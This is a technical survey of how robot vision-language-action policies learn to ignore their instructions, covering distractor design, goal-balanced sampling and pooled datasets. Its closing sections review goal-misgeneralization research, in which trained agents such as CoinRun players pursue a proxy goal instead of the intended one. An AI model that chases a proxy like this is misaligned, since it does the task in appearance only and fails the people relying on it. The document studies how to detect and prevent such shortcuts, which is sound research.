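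That may be true, but 6.2% is too low for choosing the wrong goal to be the whole problem. The 16 tasks come from three suites with different scenes, so a policy that ignored its instruction but reliably did one demonstrated task in each suite would score at least 3 out of 16, or 19%. The 16-task policy must often have failed to do any of the tasks it had been shown. The scripted recordings were usable, since 56 of them were enough to teach one task. The likely cause is therefore the training setup or the difficulty of learning many movements with it.

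The gains are also fragile. Hou and Zhao describe the 6-task run as same-scene training, which suggests that its tasks all share one layout. If they do, a policy that always carried out the same one of the five new tasks would score 20%, only four episodes below the observed 28%. The 56-task run scored a similar 27.5%, but the model had already scored 26.2% before training, so that run gained one episode. On all 59 new tasks, with 20 episodes each, the original policy scored 21.4%, the 45-task policy 22.8% and the 56-task policy 20.4%. Success on the usual tasks fell from 93.8% for the original to 89.5% for the 45-task policy and 85.5% for the 56-task policy.

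LangGap shows clearly that π0.5 fails on new goals in familiar scenes, but it gives little evidence on whether training on demonstrations of those goals fixes the problem. A better experiment would keep the new tasks' share of each training batch constant while adding recordings of the usual tasks, repeat every run several times, and include a baseline that doesn't receive the goal.

Hou and Zhao's description of the results as a fundamental limitation of current VLAs seems too strong. Ji and colleagues tested a different kind of policy, a world action model, which predicts future video along with the robot's actions. Their training method needs no new demonstrations. It adds a penalty that makes the model mark the instructed target in the first image. With this method, one world action model improved from 37.5% to 71.4% on LangGap, averaged over the three suites. The new tasks are evidently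 learnable, at least for that policy, even though the policies in LangGap's own training runs mostly failed to learn them.

### The instruction as an index

A policy that succeeds on all ten LIBERO-Goal tasks must use its instruction, because ignoring it limits success to 10%. But the policy doesn't have to understand the instruction. With ten sentences and one layout, a network can memorise ten movements and use each sentence as an index to select one, so ten arbitrary strings would work as well.

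Jiang and colleagues' results are consistent with this. When they replaced the whole LIBERO-Goal instruction with an unrelated sentence, the success rates of all four policies fell to between 4% and 12%, close to the rate expected from guessing. When they replaced only the object names with random nouns, π0.5 still completed the original task in 81.5% of episodes, apparently because the rest of the sentence was often enough to identify which of the ten tasks was meant. The two world action models relied more on the nouns, and their success rates fell to 49.0% and 61.4%.

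Li (2025), in *VLAs are Confined yet Capable of Generalizing to Novel Instructions*, got π0, an earlier model in the same series as π0.5, to perform trained tasks from text that people can't understand. He produced the text by averaging the model's internal activations over demonstrations of a task and converting them back into words. The best set of these strings produced the right LIBERO-Goal task 66% of the time, compared with 14% when he masked the instruction. An instruction therefore doesn't have to be a meaningful sentence for the model to perform the right task.

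New instructions for the same objects are a more direct test. If the policy understands "bowl", "cabinet" and "on top of", it should combine them in ways it hasn't seen. In the LIBERO-Goal scene, π0.5 scored 97% on the ten trained instructions and 30% on Hou and Zhao's nine new ones. A policy that used the instruction only to select a trained task would score close to 0%, so the model can recombine what it learned to some extent. However, success on individual tasks with a changed object ranged from 0% to 80% across the three suites. Hou and Zhao suspect that the successes occur where a new instruction resembles a trained one.

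Li found a larger drop. He built 20 tasks by recombining grasps and placements that appear separately in the training data. For example, the model had learned to put the cream cheese in the bowl and to put the bowl on top of the cabinet, but failed to put the cream cheese on the cabinet. π0 scored 95% on LIBERO-Goal. On the recombined tasks it scored 9%, and the other VLAs he tested scored at most 21%. Only six of the 20 tasks use the unchanged LIBERO-Goal layout, so new layouts or objects could account for part of the drop.

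Li raised π0's success to 83% without further training, so lack of skill doesn't explain most of the failures. He blended the stored activations of the two original tasks, shifting gradually from the one with the grasp to the one with the placement. The model could make both movements but could not select the right pair from a new sentence. Recording more goals in a single layout might teach the model more individual instructions without teaching it to combine words.

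### Datasets that vary the layout as well

A policy can use an instruction as an index to memorized movements only if the same instruction always calls for the same movement, which is no longer true once the objects' positions vary. Li reports that the VLAs he tested tend to reach for the place where an object stood during training even after it has moved, as one would expect of policies trained on fixed positions.

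Zhao and colleagues' InstructMove dataset varies objects and layouts, and every scene has at least two feasible goals. In its simplest task, the robot has to pick up one of six objects from different categories. After fine-tuning on 100 episodes per task, π0.5 reached the instructed object in 82% of episodes with familiar categories and 81% with categories that were absent from the training episodes. A policy that ignored the instruction would reach the right object about 17% of the time. When Zhao and colleagues kept 100 scenes fixed and named a different object in each, success barely changed, from 74% to 72%, which a policy that only looked up memorised movements could not achieve.

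It is unclear how much of this comes from the dataset, because π0.5 had learned the names of many objects before it was trained on InstructMove, and there is no comparison with a copy trained on scenes with only one feasible goal. The model also didn't learn when to hold still. With an empty instruction, it reached for some object in every episode.

A test on a real robot, with five target objects and at least five similar distractors per trial, partly shows what the data contributed. π0.5 reached the instructed object in 19 of 50 trials after training on 200 real demonstrations, 26 of 50 after 200 simulated ones, and 34 of 50 after 2,000 simulated and 200 real ones. Zhao and colleagues attribute the improvement to the wider range of objects in the simulated recordings. The comparison therefore tests the variety of objects more than the number of goals per scene, and the difference between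 19 and 26 successes could be due to chance.

RoboTwin-IF is much larger, with 203,148 demonstrations, and most of its sets of contrasting instructions have two goals. Ji and colleagues fine-tuned OpenWAM, a world action model, on part of it, and success on 16 held-out grasping scenes rose from 11.05% to 47.76%. Most of that gain could come from better grasping rather than better instruction following. Nearly all the scenes had two candidate objects, so a policy that ignored its instruction and always grasped the same object could come close to 50%.

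Ji and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to predict, from the model's internal activations, which object the instruction named. On the held-out scenes, its accuracy rose from 51% before fine-tuning to 66% after. A classifier that ignored the instruction would score exactly 50%. This suggests that training on paired goals made the model represent the instructed object more clearly, though classifier accuracy doesn't measure how much the model's actions depended on that representation.

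*RoboSemanticBench* (2026) prevents indexing in another way. Each episode has several blocks on the table and an instruction that contains a question, its possible answers and a list of which block stands for which answer. The robot has to move the block for the correct answer into a marked zone. The list changes between episodes, so neither the question nor the colour of a block determines the movement. But a policy could fail because it doesn't know the answer, so a low score alone would not show that it ignores its instructions.

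## Choosing distractor objects

In a layout with several feasible goals, every object except the current target is a distractor. A builder can also add objects without recording demonstrations that target them, which takes less work. Whether a distractor makes a policy use its instruction depends on how often operators pick that object up, and from which layouts.

### Three kinds of distractor

Some distractors are clutter, objects never named in any goal, such as a sponge that operators always leave alone. Others are targets only in other scenes, such as a bowl that operators pick up at one table and ignore at another. A third kind is the rival target, an object that operators pick up from the same layout when the instruction is different.

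The table shows a small dataset for each kind, with 100 recordings in each of two layouts. Each number is how many times that object was the target.

| Kind of distractor | Layout A | Layout B | Uncertainty about the goal | Goal-blind ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clutter | bottle 100, sponge 0 | bowl 100, sponge 0 | 0 bits | 100% |
| Targets only in other scenes | bottle 100, bowl 0 | bottle 0, bowl 100 | 0 bits | 100% |
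| Rival targets | bottle 50, bowl 50 | bottle 50, bowl 50 | 1 bit | 50% |

Adding objects that are never the target, whether one sponge or ten, doesn't change the last two columns, because it doesn't change the mix of goals.

Clutter can give the policy a new way to succeed without the instruction. If the bottle stood alone, the policy could reach for the only object on the table. With the sponge beside it, the policy could learn to ignore whatever is never picked up, which also works on every recording. It may then fail when somebody asks for the sponge, because it has only seen operators leave it alone.

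The problem is easier to miss when the distractors are targets from other scenes, because counts over the whole dataset look balanced. The bottle and the bowl are each the target 100 times and a distractor 100 times, but a policy can tell which one to take from the layout alone. In one example from *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, three policies trained on a large pooled dataset were told to "put the spoon on the towel". All three picked up a Coke can instead, a task that occurs only in a different part of the dataset.

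The same paper reproduces this problem in a small real-robot experiment. The researchers trained a copy of π0 on two sets of recordings, each with its own camera position and target object. When they combined one camera position with the other object's instruction, the policy succeeded 20% of the time and often did the task that usually went with that camera position. They then added demonstrations of a third object, filmed from both positions. Success rose to 75%, and the policy stopped using the camera position to choose the task. The researchers' explanation is that the third object connects the two sets. A related possibility is that each camera position now came with two goals and so no longer determined the task.

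### Taking the usual target away

In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested how strongly a familiar target attracts a policy. They gave 15 new instructions to three VLAs trained on LIBERO. The instructions came from one suite of their LIBERO-CF benchmark, and each named an object that had only been in the background during training. They then removed the object that the policies had learned to pick up in each scene and repeated the instructions. They measured task success and contact, meaning whether the gripper touched the instructed object at all.

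| Policy | Contact, usual target present | Contact, usual target removed | Success, usual target present | Success, usual target removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 6.8% | 31.9% | 1.1% | 14.4% |
| π0 | 70.9% | 92.7% | 34.4% | 51.1% |
| π0.5 | 39.3% | 68.5% | 24.4% | 54.4% |
| Average | 39.0% | 64.4% | 20.0% | 40.0% |

Removing the usual target doubled success on average, with the same instructions and training. Many of the failures therefore came from the presence of that target and not from an inability to find or lift the new one. The "never picked up" cue should also carry limited weight, since π0 touched the previously ignored object in 93% of trials once the usual target was gone, perhaps because it had handled similar objects in pretraining.

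Some of the gain may come from having one object fewer on the table, which gives the arm less to bump into and makes a policy that reaches for objects at random more likely to touch the right one. Removing some other object instead would show how large this effect is. OpenVLA-OFT also still missed the instructed object in about two thirds of trials, so the presence of the usual target wasn't the only cause of its failures.

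Each object should be the target in some recordings of a layout and a distractor in others. If operators pick up an object whenever it is present, the agent learns to reach for it on sight. Recordings in which the operator takes something else while that object is present discourage this habit.

The removal experiment supports this only indirectly, since it changed the test scenes and not the training data. Fang and colleagues tested it more directly on a real robot by fine-tuning π0.5 on 20 demonstrations of one usual task per scene, plus zero, one or two demonstrations of each alternative task. In ten trials on each of four alternative tasks, the policy succeeded in 3 of 40 trials with no alternative demonstrations, 8 with one per task and 22 with two.

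Most of that improvement came from two tasks that put a cup in a new place, where the extra demonstrations also teach a new movement. In the other two tasks, the target was the left or right of three identical cups instead of the usual middle one. Successes there were 0, 4 and 6 out of 20, so two demonstrations against 20 did little to break the habit of choosing the middle cup.

The builder doesn't have to repeat each layout exactly. In the pick-and-place test from *APT* described earlier, each scene held four random objects in random positions, and the target was picked at random from the four. Each exact layout had only one goal, but no general rule predicts the target from the picture, so a policy can avoid using the instruction only by memorising individual scenes.

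### Number, similarity, position and variety

Adding equally common rival targets lowers the goal-blind ceiling. Adding clutter doesn't, but it does make the task harder in other ways.

*Distracted Robot* (Rasouli, Alban et al., 2025) tested policies in 6,000 simulated scenes with one to 12 household objects added at random. The success rate of π0 fell from 71.1% in the original scenes to 47.0%, and another VLA, CogACT, fell from 74.3% to 48.0%. The decline levelled off after about five distractors. These policies had not trained on the cluttered scenes, so the result doesn't show that five distractors are enough in training. It does suggest that a builder with limited time gains more from recording data for another goal than from adding a sixth distractor.

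In *LabDex* (2026), a benchmark for laboratory work, π0.5 always picked up a 200 ml beaker when no distractors were present, and objects similar to it in look and shape interfered the most. In real-robot trials by Fang and colleagues, however, a shared shape did not always lead to more errors. With cans of Coke, Sprite and Fanta, π0.5 reached for the instructed can in 19 of 20 trials on the two rarely demonstrated drinks. With a roll of tape, a mustard bottle and a Pringles tube, it reached for the right object in 14 of 20, and with the three identical cups, in 5 of 20. The cans differ in colour and brand, which a pretrained model probably knows well, whereas the cups differ only in position.

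A distractor is most useful when it differs from the target in the property that the instruction should control. If a red cup always stands beside a green bowl, a policy can succeed by using the colour word and ignoring the noun. If the red cup stands beside a blue cup, the policy has to use the colour word, and if the two cups are identical, it has to use "left" or "right". Operators have to pick up each cup in some of the demonstrations, though, or the policy can learn to avoid the blue one.

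Position can also give the target away. If the bottle always stands on the left and the bowl on the right, the policy still needs the instruction to choose between them, but it can treat the instruction as a choice between two memorised places. The objects should therefore swap places between recordings. The builder should also leave enough room around each object, because crowding causes many failures that have nothing to do with choosing the wrong goal. π0 touched a distractor in 84% of Rasouli and colleagues' simulated trials. Hiding part of the target also reduced performance, and most of the drop had occurred by the time about 20% of the target was hidden.

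Distractors should vary between episodes independently of the goal. LIBERO-Object breaks this rule because its distractors identify the task. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* shows that variety tied to the task can hurt performance. Increasing the number of camera positions from two to ten while giving each task its own position reduced a small VLA's success on new combinations of task and camera to zero. A different set of clutter for each task would probably have the same effect. Fixing the layout before sampling the goal, as the RoboTwin-IF generator does, avoids this problem.

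### Adding objects by editing images

Recording cluttered scenes takes operator time, so researchers have tried editing the images of existing recordings instead. Two early examples, ROSIE and GenAug, both from 2023, used image generators to do this. The recorded movements stay the same, so the edits must not block the arm's path or hide the target.

In *Improving Robotic Manipulation Robustness via NICE Scene Surgery*, Pakdamansavoji, Pourkeshavarz and colleagues (2025) test NICE, a method that finds the distractors in an image and removes them, changes their texture or replaces them with other objects. It leaves the target and the instruction unchanged. They fine-tuned four copies of π0 on 42 distractor-free recordings per skill, and three of the copies also got additional data. They then tested each copy in 216 trials on a real robot, with zero to 16 distractors on the table.

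| Additional data | Success | Hit a distractor | Reached for the wrong object |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 38% | 34% |
| Real scenes with eight distractors | 53% | 22% | 16% |
| Real scenes with varying numbers of distractors | 65% | 27% | 14% |
| Edited versions of the eight-distractor scenes | 64% | 15% | 10% |

Nine real recordings per skill with eight distractors halved the rate of reaching for the wrong object. Editing those nine into 54 lowered it further, from 16% to 10%, but with 216 trials, part of that difference could be luck. The edited set was also six times as large, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of variety from that of quantity. Rasouli and colleagues, from the same laboratory, report the same success and collision rates for the policies with no additional data and with varied real scenes, so the two sets of results appear to come from one experiment and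 shouldn't be counted as independent confirmation.

None of these edits makes the instruction more necessary, because the arm still moves to the original target. *World Models with Configurable Perception* (2026) uses an editing prompt that forbids adding a second copy, a substitute or a look-alike of any object involved in the task. *World-Gymnast* (2026) starts 10% of its training episodes from images with added objects, all irrelevant to the task. These choices are sensible for teaching a robot to ignore clutter, but teaching it to use its instruction needs a scene that contains a substitute for the target and a recording in which the operator picks up the substitute.

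Editing could also introduce its own cue. If generated objects are always distractors and photographed ones are always targets, a policy might learn to avoid anything with the slight blur or odd shadow of an edited object. Editing some of the targets too would reduce this risk.

A policy can become more robust to new objects even if none are added to its training data. *Augmentron* (Tandon, Doriwala and colleagues, 2026) replaced the backgrounds and table surfaces in half of the training recordings and kept the task objects. On three real tasks, such as putting a cup on a saucer, success with unfamiliar distractors rose from 18.0% to 45.3%. In a separate comparison with longer training, a policy whose extra training images had crude corruptions outside the robot and task objects reached 52.0%. Policies can apparently learn to ignore everything except a few familiar objects. But each task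 used different objects, so a policy could achieve these results without using its instruction.

Swapping target objects between scenes is more promising because it breaks the link between a scene and its object. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, edits that did this lowered the policy's tendency to do the scene's usual task from 0.8 to 0.25 on a real robot and from 1.0 to 0.68 in simulation, on a scale where 0 means it never did that task. However, if the edited table has only one object that operators ever pick up, the policy can still take that object without using the instruction.

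### Ignoring clutter and following the goal

A policy can keep doing the same task when irrelevant objects appear and still fail to switch tasks when the goal changes, so robustness to clutter does not show that the policy follows its goal.

In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) added objects from a set of 416 unfamiliar kinds to LIBERO's scenes and kept each task the same. Success barely fell for five of the policies they tested, which they took as a sign that these policies focus on the target objects. But success dropped sharply when they moved the target, so they concluded that the policies may have memorised its position. A policy that always reaches for the same place would also ignore added objects, whatever the instruction.

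They then kept the scene the same and changed the goal, for example from the alphabet soup to the tomato sauce. Success fell almost to zero, and the policies tended to carry out the original task. No instruction named the objects added in the earlier test, so they were clutter, and that test couldn't have detected this failure.

Fei and colleagues also built a training set of more than 20,000 recordings with varied scenes. According to the supplement to *LIBERO-Plus*, they produced the recordings with added objects by replaying existing movements and keeping the successful ones. Training on the full set raised success under layout changes, which include added objects and moved targets, from 68.7% to 77.6%. The replayed movements always lead to the original target, so these recordings don't add any need for a policy to use its instruction.

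The same model can score very differently on the two kinds of test. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) lists π0.5 as the best of fourteen models on LIBERO-Plus, with 84.6% over all seven kinds of change, which include lighting, camera position and rephrased instructions. Hou and Zhao measured 21.4% for π0.5 on new goals in unchanged LIBERO scenes. Hou and Zhao may have used a different copy of the model, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of 63 points.

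## Balancing which goals appear in which scenes

Even when a layout allows four goals, an agent can usually guess the goal from the layout alone if operators nearly always pursue the same one. The builder can check for this with a joint table that counts the recordings of each goal (columns) from each layout (rows). Task-balanced sampling means controlling how many examples come from each cell, either when operators record or when the training program draws examples.

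Here is a small dataset with four layouts:

| Layout | Open the drawer | Pick up the bottle | Pick up the bowl | Pick up the cup | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 100 |
| B | 5 | 85 | 5 | 5 | 100 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 85 | 5 | 100 |
| D | 5 | 5 | 5 | 85 | 100 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 400 |

The totals in this dataset are balanced, with 100 recordings for every goal and 100 for every layout, but the layout still largely predicts the goal. Once the layout is known, only 0.85 bits of uncertainty about the goal remain, compared with 2 bits if every combination of goal and layout had 25 recordings. A policy that ignores the goal and always does the layout's usual task succeeds 85% of the time when the test has the same mix of goals. With the even split, it could succeed only 25% of the time.

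Even when the goal is independent of the layout, a policy can often succeed without using its goal input. If "open the drawer" made up 85% of the recordings in every layout, a policy that always opened the drawer would succeed 85% of the time.

Each layout's recordings should be split equally among the goals that are feasible in it, so if three goals are feasible, each gets a third. The total number of recordings per goal may then differ, because some goals are feasible in more layouts than others, but this doesn't raise the best score an agent can reach while ignoring its goal. A simple sampler picks a layout, then one of its feasible goals with equal probability, then a recording of that goal, then a frame. Picking frames directly would favour goals whose demonstrations take longer.

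Scenes with several balanced goals also have to make up enough of the data. Suppose 10% of scenes have four equally frequent goals and the other 90% have one. A policy that ignores its goal succeeds in all of the single-goal scenes and a quarter of the four-goal scenes, so it fails in only 7.5% of episodes. If the sampler draws each four-goal scene nine times as often as each single-goal scene, the two groups contribute equally to training and the policy fails in 37.5% of training episodes.

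### Repairing an unbalanced table

If the 400 recordings in the table already exist, recording more is the most reliable fix, but it takes the most work. Operators would have to add 960 recordings, more than twice the original dataset, to bring every cell to 85. A smaller effort still helps if all of it goes to the rare cells. Adding 20 recordings to each of them, 240 in total, would lower the goal-blind ceiling from 85% to 53%.

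Discarding recordings takes no operator time, but keeping five per cell would leave only 80 of the 400.

Reweighting keeps all the recordings and multiplies each one's training penalty by a factor that compensates for its rarity. In the table, the factor is 0.29 for a layout's usual goal and 5 for each of the others, so a rare recording counts 17 times as much as a common one. The few rare recordings dominate the average. The 100 recordings in a layout are equivalent to about 26 equally weighted ones, by the standard formula for effective sample size (the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares).

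The builder can also balance the minibatches, the small groups of examples that a network trains on at each step. A random batch of 120 examples from layout A contains on average 102 for the drawer and 6 for each other goal, while a balanced batch contains 30 for each goal. Balanced batches have the same average effect as reweighting, but their updates are less noisy because they don't depend on a few heavily weighted examples. They also keep the share of rare goals constant when the builder adds other data, which would prevent the dilution that Hou and Zhao suspected in LangGap.

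Neither reweighting nor balanced minibatches adds any information about the rare goals. By the time the network has seen each drawer recording in layout A once, it has seen each bottle recording 17 times. It can easily memorise the five bottle recordings, including accidental details such as the afternoon light. The goal-blind ceiling is nominally 25%, but the policy may be using the instruction only to select which memorised recording to replay. A builder can detect this by holding back a recording or two from some of the rare cells. If the penalty keeps falling on the repeated recordings but rises on the held-back ones, the rare recordings are being repeated too often.

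A compromise is to sample goals in proportion to the square root of their counts. The usual goal then makes up 58% of the examples from each layout, and the others make up 14% each. Rare recordings repeat about four times as often as common ones, compared with 17 times under equal sampling, but an agent that ignores the goal can still be right on up to 58% of examples.

### Balanced commands in driving

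A driving policy needs a goal input because the view at an intersection doesn't reveal which way the passenger wants to go. In *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning*, Codevilla, Müller and colleagues (2017) trained a policy that steers a simulated car from camera images and one of four commands: follow the road, turn left, go straight or turn right at the next intersection. The human driver pressed a button to record the command when approaching each intersection. Each minibatch of 120 examples contained 30 for each command. Ordinary driving is mostly road-following, so randomly sampled batches would presumably have contained few turns.

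Codevilla and colleagues compared two ways of using the command. In one, the network takes the command as an extra input alongside the image. In the other, the command selects one of several output branches, one for each command, which share the part of the network that processes the image. They designed the branched version because the network with the extra input "is not forced to take the commands into account".

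The table shows how often each policy reached its destination in 50 test drives per town. The training data came from Town 1 only.

| Policy | Success, Town 1 | Success, Town 2 | Distance per infraction, Town 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No goal input | 20% | 26% | 5.76 km |
| Arrow pointing to the destination | 24% | 30% | 1.87 km |
| Command as an extra input | 78% | 52% | 3.97 km |
| Command selects a branch | 88% | 64% | 2.34 km |

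In Town 1, the policy with no goal input drove the furthest between infractions such as collisions or leaving the lane. Codevilla and colleagues explain that it was free to take the easier route at each intersection. Measuring only driving quality would therefore have favoured this policy.

The arrow also shows that a goal input can be accurate but of little use. The car received the exact direction to its destination at every step, but it tended to leave the road trying to drive straight there. Codevilla and colleagues conclude that a simple network doesn't learn by itself to turn a direction into a sequence of turns. The policy with the arrow may also have trained on fewer turns, since they describe balanced minibatches only for the policies that receive commands.

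The branched policy did better than the one with the extra input in both towns and on a small real truck, where it missed no turns and the other missed 11.1%. Branching therefore seems to help, though the gap in Town 1 is only five drives. The benefit of balancing is harder to judge because Codevilla and colleagues didn't train a version without it.

Their sampler also balanced only how often each command appeared overall, not how often it appeared in each scene. If the driver always turned left at a particular corner, a policy could still infer the command from the view of that corner, however many right turns the dataset contained elsewhere. The results in Town 2 are reassuring because the policy had never seen those corners, so it can't have memorised which way the driver turned there.

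### Pooling datasets from different laboratories

Balance is harder to achieve when a dataset combines recordings from many laboratories. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* examined 27 sub-datasets of Open X-Embodiment, a public collection of more than a million robot recordings. To compare the recordings, it used pretrained networks to convert each one's first image and instruction into lists of numbers. Images within a sub-dataset were much more alike than images in datasets used to train vision models. This held even for DROID, a robot dataset built to increase diversity. The sub-datasets also formed separate clusters with little overlap, a pattern the paper calls fragmentation.

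They quantify the resulting shortcut with the mutual information between two factors. One factor, u, covers what matters for the task, such as the instruction, and the other, v, covers what doesn't, such as the camera position. They normalise it as

2 I(u; v) / (H(u) + H(v)),

which is 0 if the factors are independent and 1 if each determines the other. For two equally large sub-datasets that have no goals and no camera positions in common, the value is

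4 / (C + 4),

where C is the sum of the entropies of both factors within both sub-datasets. The camera position identifies the sub-dataset, which provides exactly 1 bit of information about the goal. More variety within the sub-datasets increases the entropies in the denominator and so lowers the normalised value.

Variety in goals and variety in camera positions have the same effect on the formula, but they affect a goal-blind policy very differently. Suppose each laboratory films a single goal from eight equally common camera positions. Then C is 6 bits and the normalised value falls from 1 to 0.4, but the camera position still determines the goal, so a goal-blind policy can succeed every time. If each laboratory instead films eight goals from one position, the value is also 0.4, but a goal-blind policy can succeed only one time in eight. H(g | o) is the better number to track because it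 differs between the two cases.

The paper's formula for sub-datasets that overlap has a related problem. It puts an upper limit on the normalised value, and the limit falls to 0 when the sub-datasets share all their goals and camera positions. But sharing isn't enough if the frequencies differ. Suppose laboratories 1 and 2 both record two goals from both camera positions. Laboratory 1 records the drawer 90% of the time and uses camera A 90% of the time, choosing the two independently. Laboratory 2 does the same with the bottle and camera B. The pooled table is:

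| Camera | Open the drawer | Pick up the bottle |
|---|---|---|
| A | 41% | 9% |
| B | 9% | 41% |

The two goals are equally common, and within each laboratory the camera gives no information about the goal. But when the data are pooled across laboratories, a policy that relies on the camera picks the right goal 82% of the time. The normalised value is 0.32 rather than 0, so the limit must require a further condition on frequencies.

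Reweighting whole sub-datasets can't fix the imbalance in this example. Builders often sample some sub-datasets more than others, and the paper cites work in which performance improved after developers gave fragmented sub-datasets less weight and more cohesive ones more. But no weighting of the two laboratories brings the goal-blind ceiling below 82%, while weighting the four cells equally lowers it to 50%.

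The researchers tested their account in LIBERO with two sub-datasets, each pairing its own range of camera positions with its own set of object positions. They then swapped the pairings, so that a policy relying on the camera would reach for the wrong place. They varied the width of the camera ranges, the distance between the centres of the ranges, and the number and arrangement of object positions. More variety within the sub-datasets and smaller gaps between them reduced reliance on the shortcut in π0 and in MiniVLA, a small VLA. Both models went from no successes to some, and stopped following the camera before they learned to complete the task. A policy without a language input also benefited from changes to the camera positions, but not from more object positions.

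Widening two camera ranges while keeping their centres fixed brings their edges closer together, which makes the camera position a less clear cue to the goal. This may explain why wider ranges helped, since extra camera positions don't by themselves make the goal less predictable.

The paper's real-robot experiment shows that a builder may not have to fill every cell. Adding the third object described earlier raised success to 75% on combinations of camera and instruction that had no recordings. Filling the empty cells with an image generator, which rendered each recording from the other camera's position, raised success from 20% to 55%. It also reduced the shortcut score, on which 1 means the policy always does the camera's usual task, from 0.6 to 0.15, while the third object reduced it to 0. The third object may have helped more because generated views contain errors, or because the new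 demonstrations also gave the policy more practice.

### How often the shortcut has to fail

How many scenes must contradict the shortcut before an agent stops using it? The earliest systematic evidence comes from video games. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) used reinforcement learning (training by reward instead of by example) to train agents on CoinRun, a game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to a coin. They rewarded the agents only for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level in training. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level.

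They then trained more agents, each with the coin placed at random in a different share of the levels. Placing it at random in just 2% of levels greatly reduced how often the agent missed the coin, and larger shares reduced this further. In a maze game, they enlarged the region where a piece of cheese could appear, starting from one fixed square in the upper right corner. The agent kept using the location as a cue until the region was quite large. Placing the cheese a few squares from the corner hardly conflicts with a strategy of going to the corner, so slight variation in every scene may do less than strong variation in a few.

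Agents that see only the game, with no separate goal input, must infer from reward what to pursue. In *Addressing Goal Misgeneralization with Natural Language Interfaces*, a University of Amsterdam master's thesis, Starace (2023) tried to address this by giving agents descriptions of their tasks, such as "go to the key". The idea is that a description can distinguish tasks that the same reward would fit, but this helps only if the agent uses it. Partial instructions can also leave room for shortcuts. In *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, Dorn et al. trained agents in a simple environment where an explicit input could specify some goals but not others. The agents generally pursued a mixture of goals, and subtle features of the environment seemed to influence which one they chose.

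The main lesson still applies if one treats each pair of layout and instruction as a separate game level. "Do the layout's usual task" then corresponds to "run to the right", and the levels where this strategy fails are the pairs with a less common goal. These pairs account for 15% of the recordings in the 85/5/5/5 table and 7.5% in the dataset where one scene in ten has four goals. A robot may need a larger or smaller share than the CoinRun agent's 2%, though, since the threshold varies even among simple games.

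### A theorem about rare scenes

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, formalize the question of how many scenes must contradict the shortcut. They compare a true goal, such as reaching the cheese, with a proxy goal, such as reaching the corner. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal, as when the cheese lies in the corner. It is distinguishing if some policy optimal for the proxy falls short of the best possible true-goal score by more than a constant C.

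Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training and β their share after deployment. All other levels are non-distinguishing, and scores run from 0 to 1. Because training is never perfect, a trained policy's average score may fall below the best possible by up to ε, the optimisation tolerance. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if α ≤ ε, some policy within the tolerance pursues the proxy perfectly after deployment and falls short on the true goal by more than βC.

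The proof uses a policy that is optimal for the proxy in every level but does badly on the true goal in the distinguishing levels. It loses nothing in the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in each distinguishing level, so its average loss in training is at most α, which is within the tolerance. After deployment it loses more than C in a share β of the levels. If α is 1%, β is 100% and C is 0.9, the policy loses at most 0.01 on average in training and more than 0.9 after deployment.

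The theorem shows that such a policy can pass training, but not that training will produce it. In the dataset where ignoring the goal loses 7.5% of episodes, a goal-blind policy can pass any training process that tolerates a 7.5-point drop. The result applies only by analogy to robots that learn from recordings, because their training minimises average movement error, in which a wrong choice at a decision point counts for even less.

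Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training against the worst case instead of the average. A policy's regret in a level is the best possible score there minus the policy's own score. The minimax regret objective is to find the policy with the smallest regret when an adversary, in practice a program that selects levels, chooses the mix of levels that makes that regret largest. A policy that always goes to the corner has a low average loss when distinguishing levels are rare, but its worst-case regret is high because the adversary can select those levels every time.

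Their second theorem guarantees that any policy within ε of the minimax optimum scores within ε of the best possible after deployment, for any α and β. Since the policy can see which level it is in, some policy is optimal in every level and so has no regret. The minimum worst-case regret is therefore 0, and a policy within ε of it has a regret of at most ε on every mix of levels, including the one at deployment.

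The guarantee requires that the adversary can reach the distinguishing levels and that the reward is correct in them. It also weakens if the adversary is imperfect or the policy sees only part of the level.

### Sampling more where the agent fails

In practice, adversarial level selection adapts sampling to the agent's failures. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two versions of it against domain randomization, which draws levels from a fixed mix throughout training. Robust prioritized level replay samples levels from the same mix, estimates the agent's regret in each, and stores those with the highest regret for further training. The other version, ACCEL, also makes small random edits to stored levels and keeps the edited ones with the highest regret.

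They ran the methods in three maze games on a 15 × 15 grid and varied α, the share of distinguishing levels, from one in 100,000 to one in ten. In one game the cheese usually lay in the corner, and in another it usually lay on a dish. In the third, the agent collected keys to open chests, and a typical training level had 3 keys and 10 chests. A distinguishing level had 10 keys and 3 chests, so an agent that had learned to value keys would waste time collecting more than it needed.

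With domain randomization, agents pursued the wrong goal until distinguishing levels made up about 10% of training in the corner and chest games and about 1% in the dish game. The adaptive methods generally needed fewer of these levels. In the corner game, all of them produced agents that pursued the cheese when distinguishing levels made up 1%, and some did so at lower shares. As the theory predicts, the adversary picked distinguishing levels more often than they occurred in the underlying mix, except in one case in the chest game.

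The results depended heavily on how well the adversary estimated regret. With exact regret, which a program computed by solving each maze, ACCEL produced agents that pursued the true goal in all three games at every α above 0. Outside simple games, the best possible score is usually unknown, so the practical estimate subtracts the agent's recent average score from the highest score it has reached in that level. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse than domain randomization in the chest game. High scores are unlikely to occur by chance in levels with few chests, so the highest score stayed low there, and the estimated regret was low in exactly the levels the agent needed to train on.

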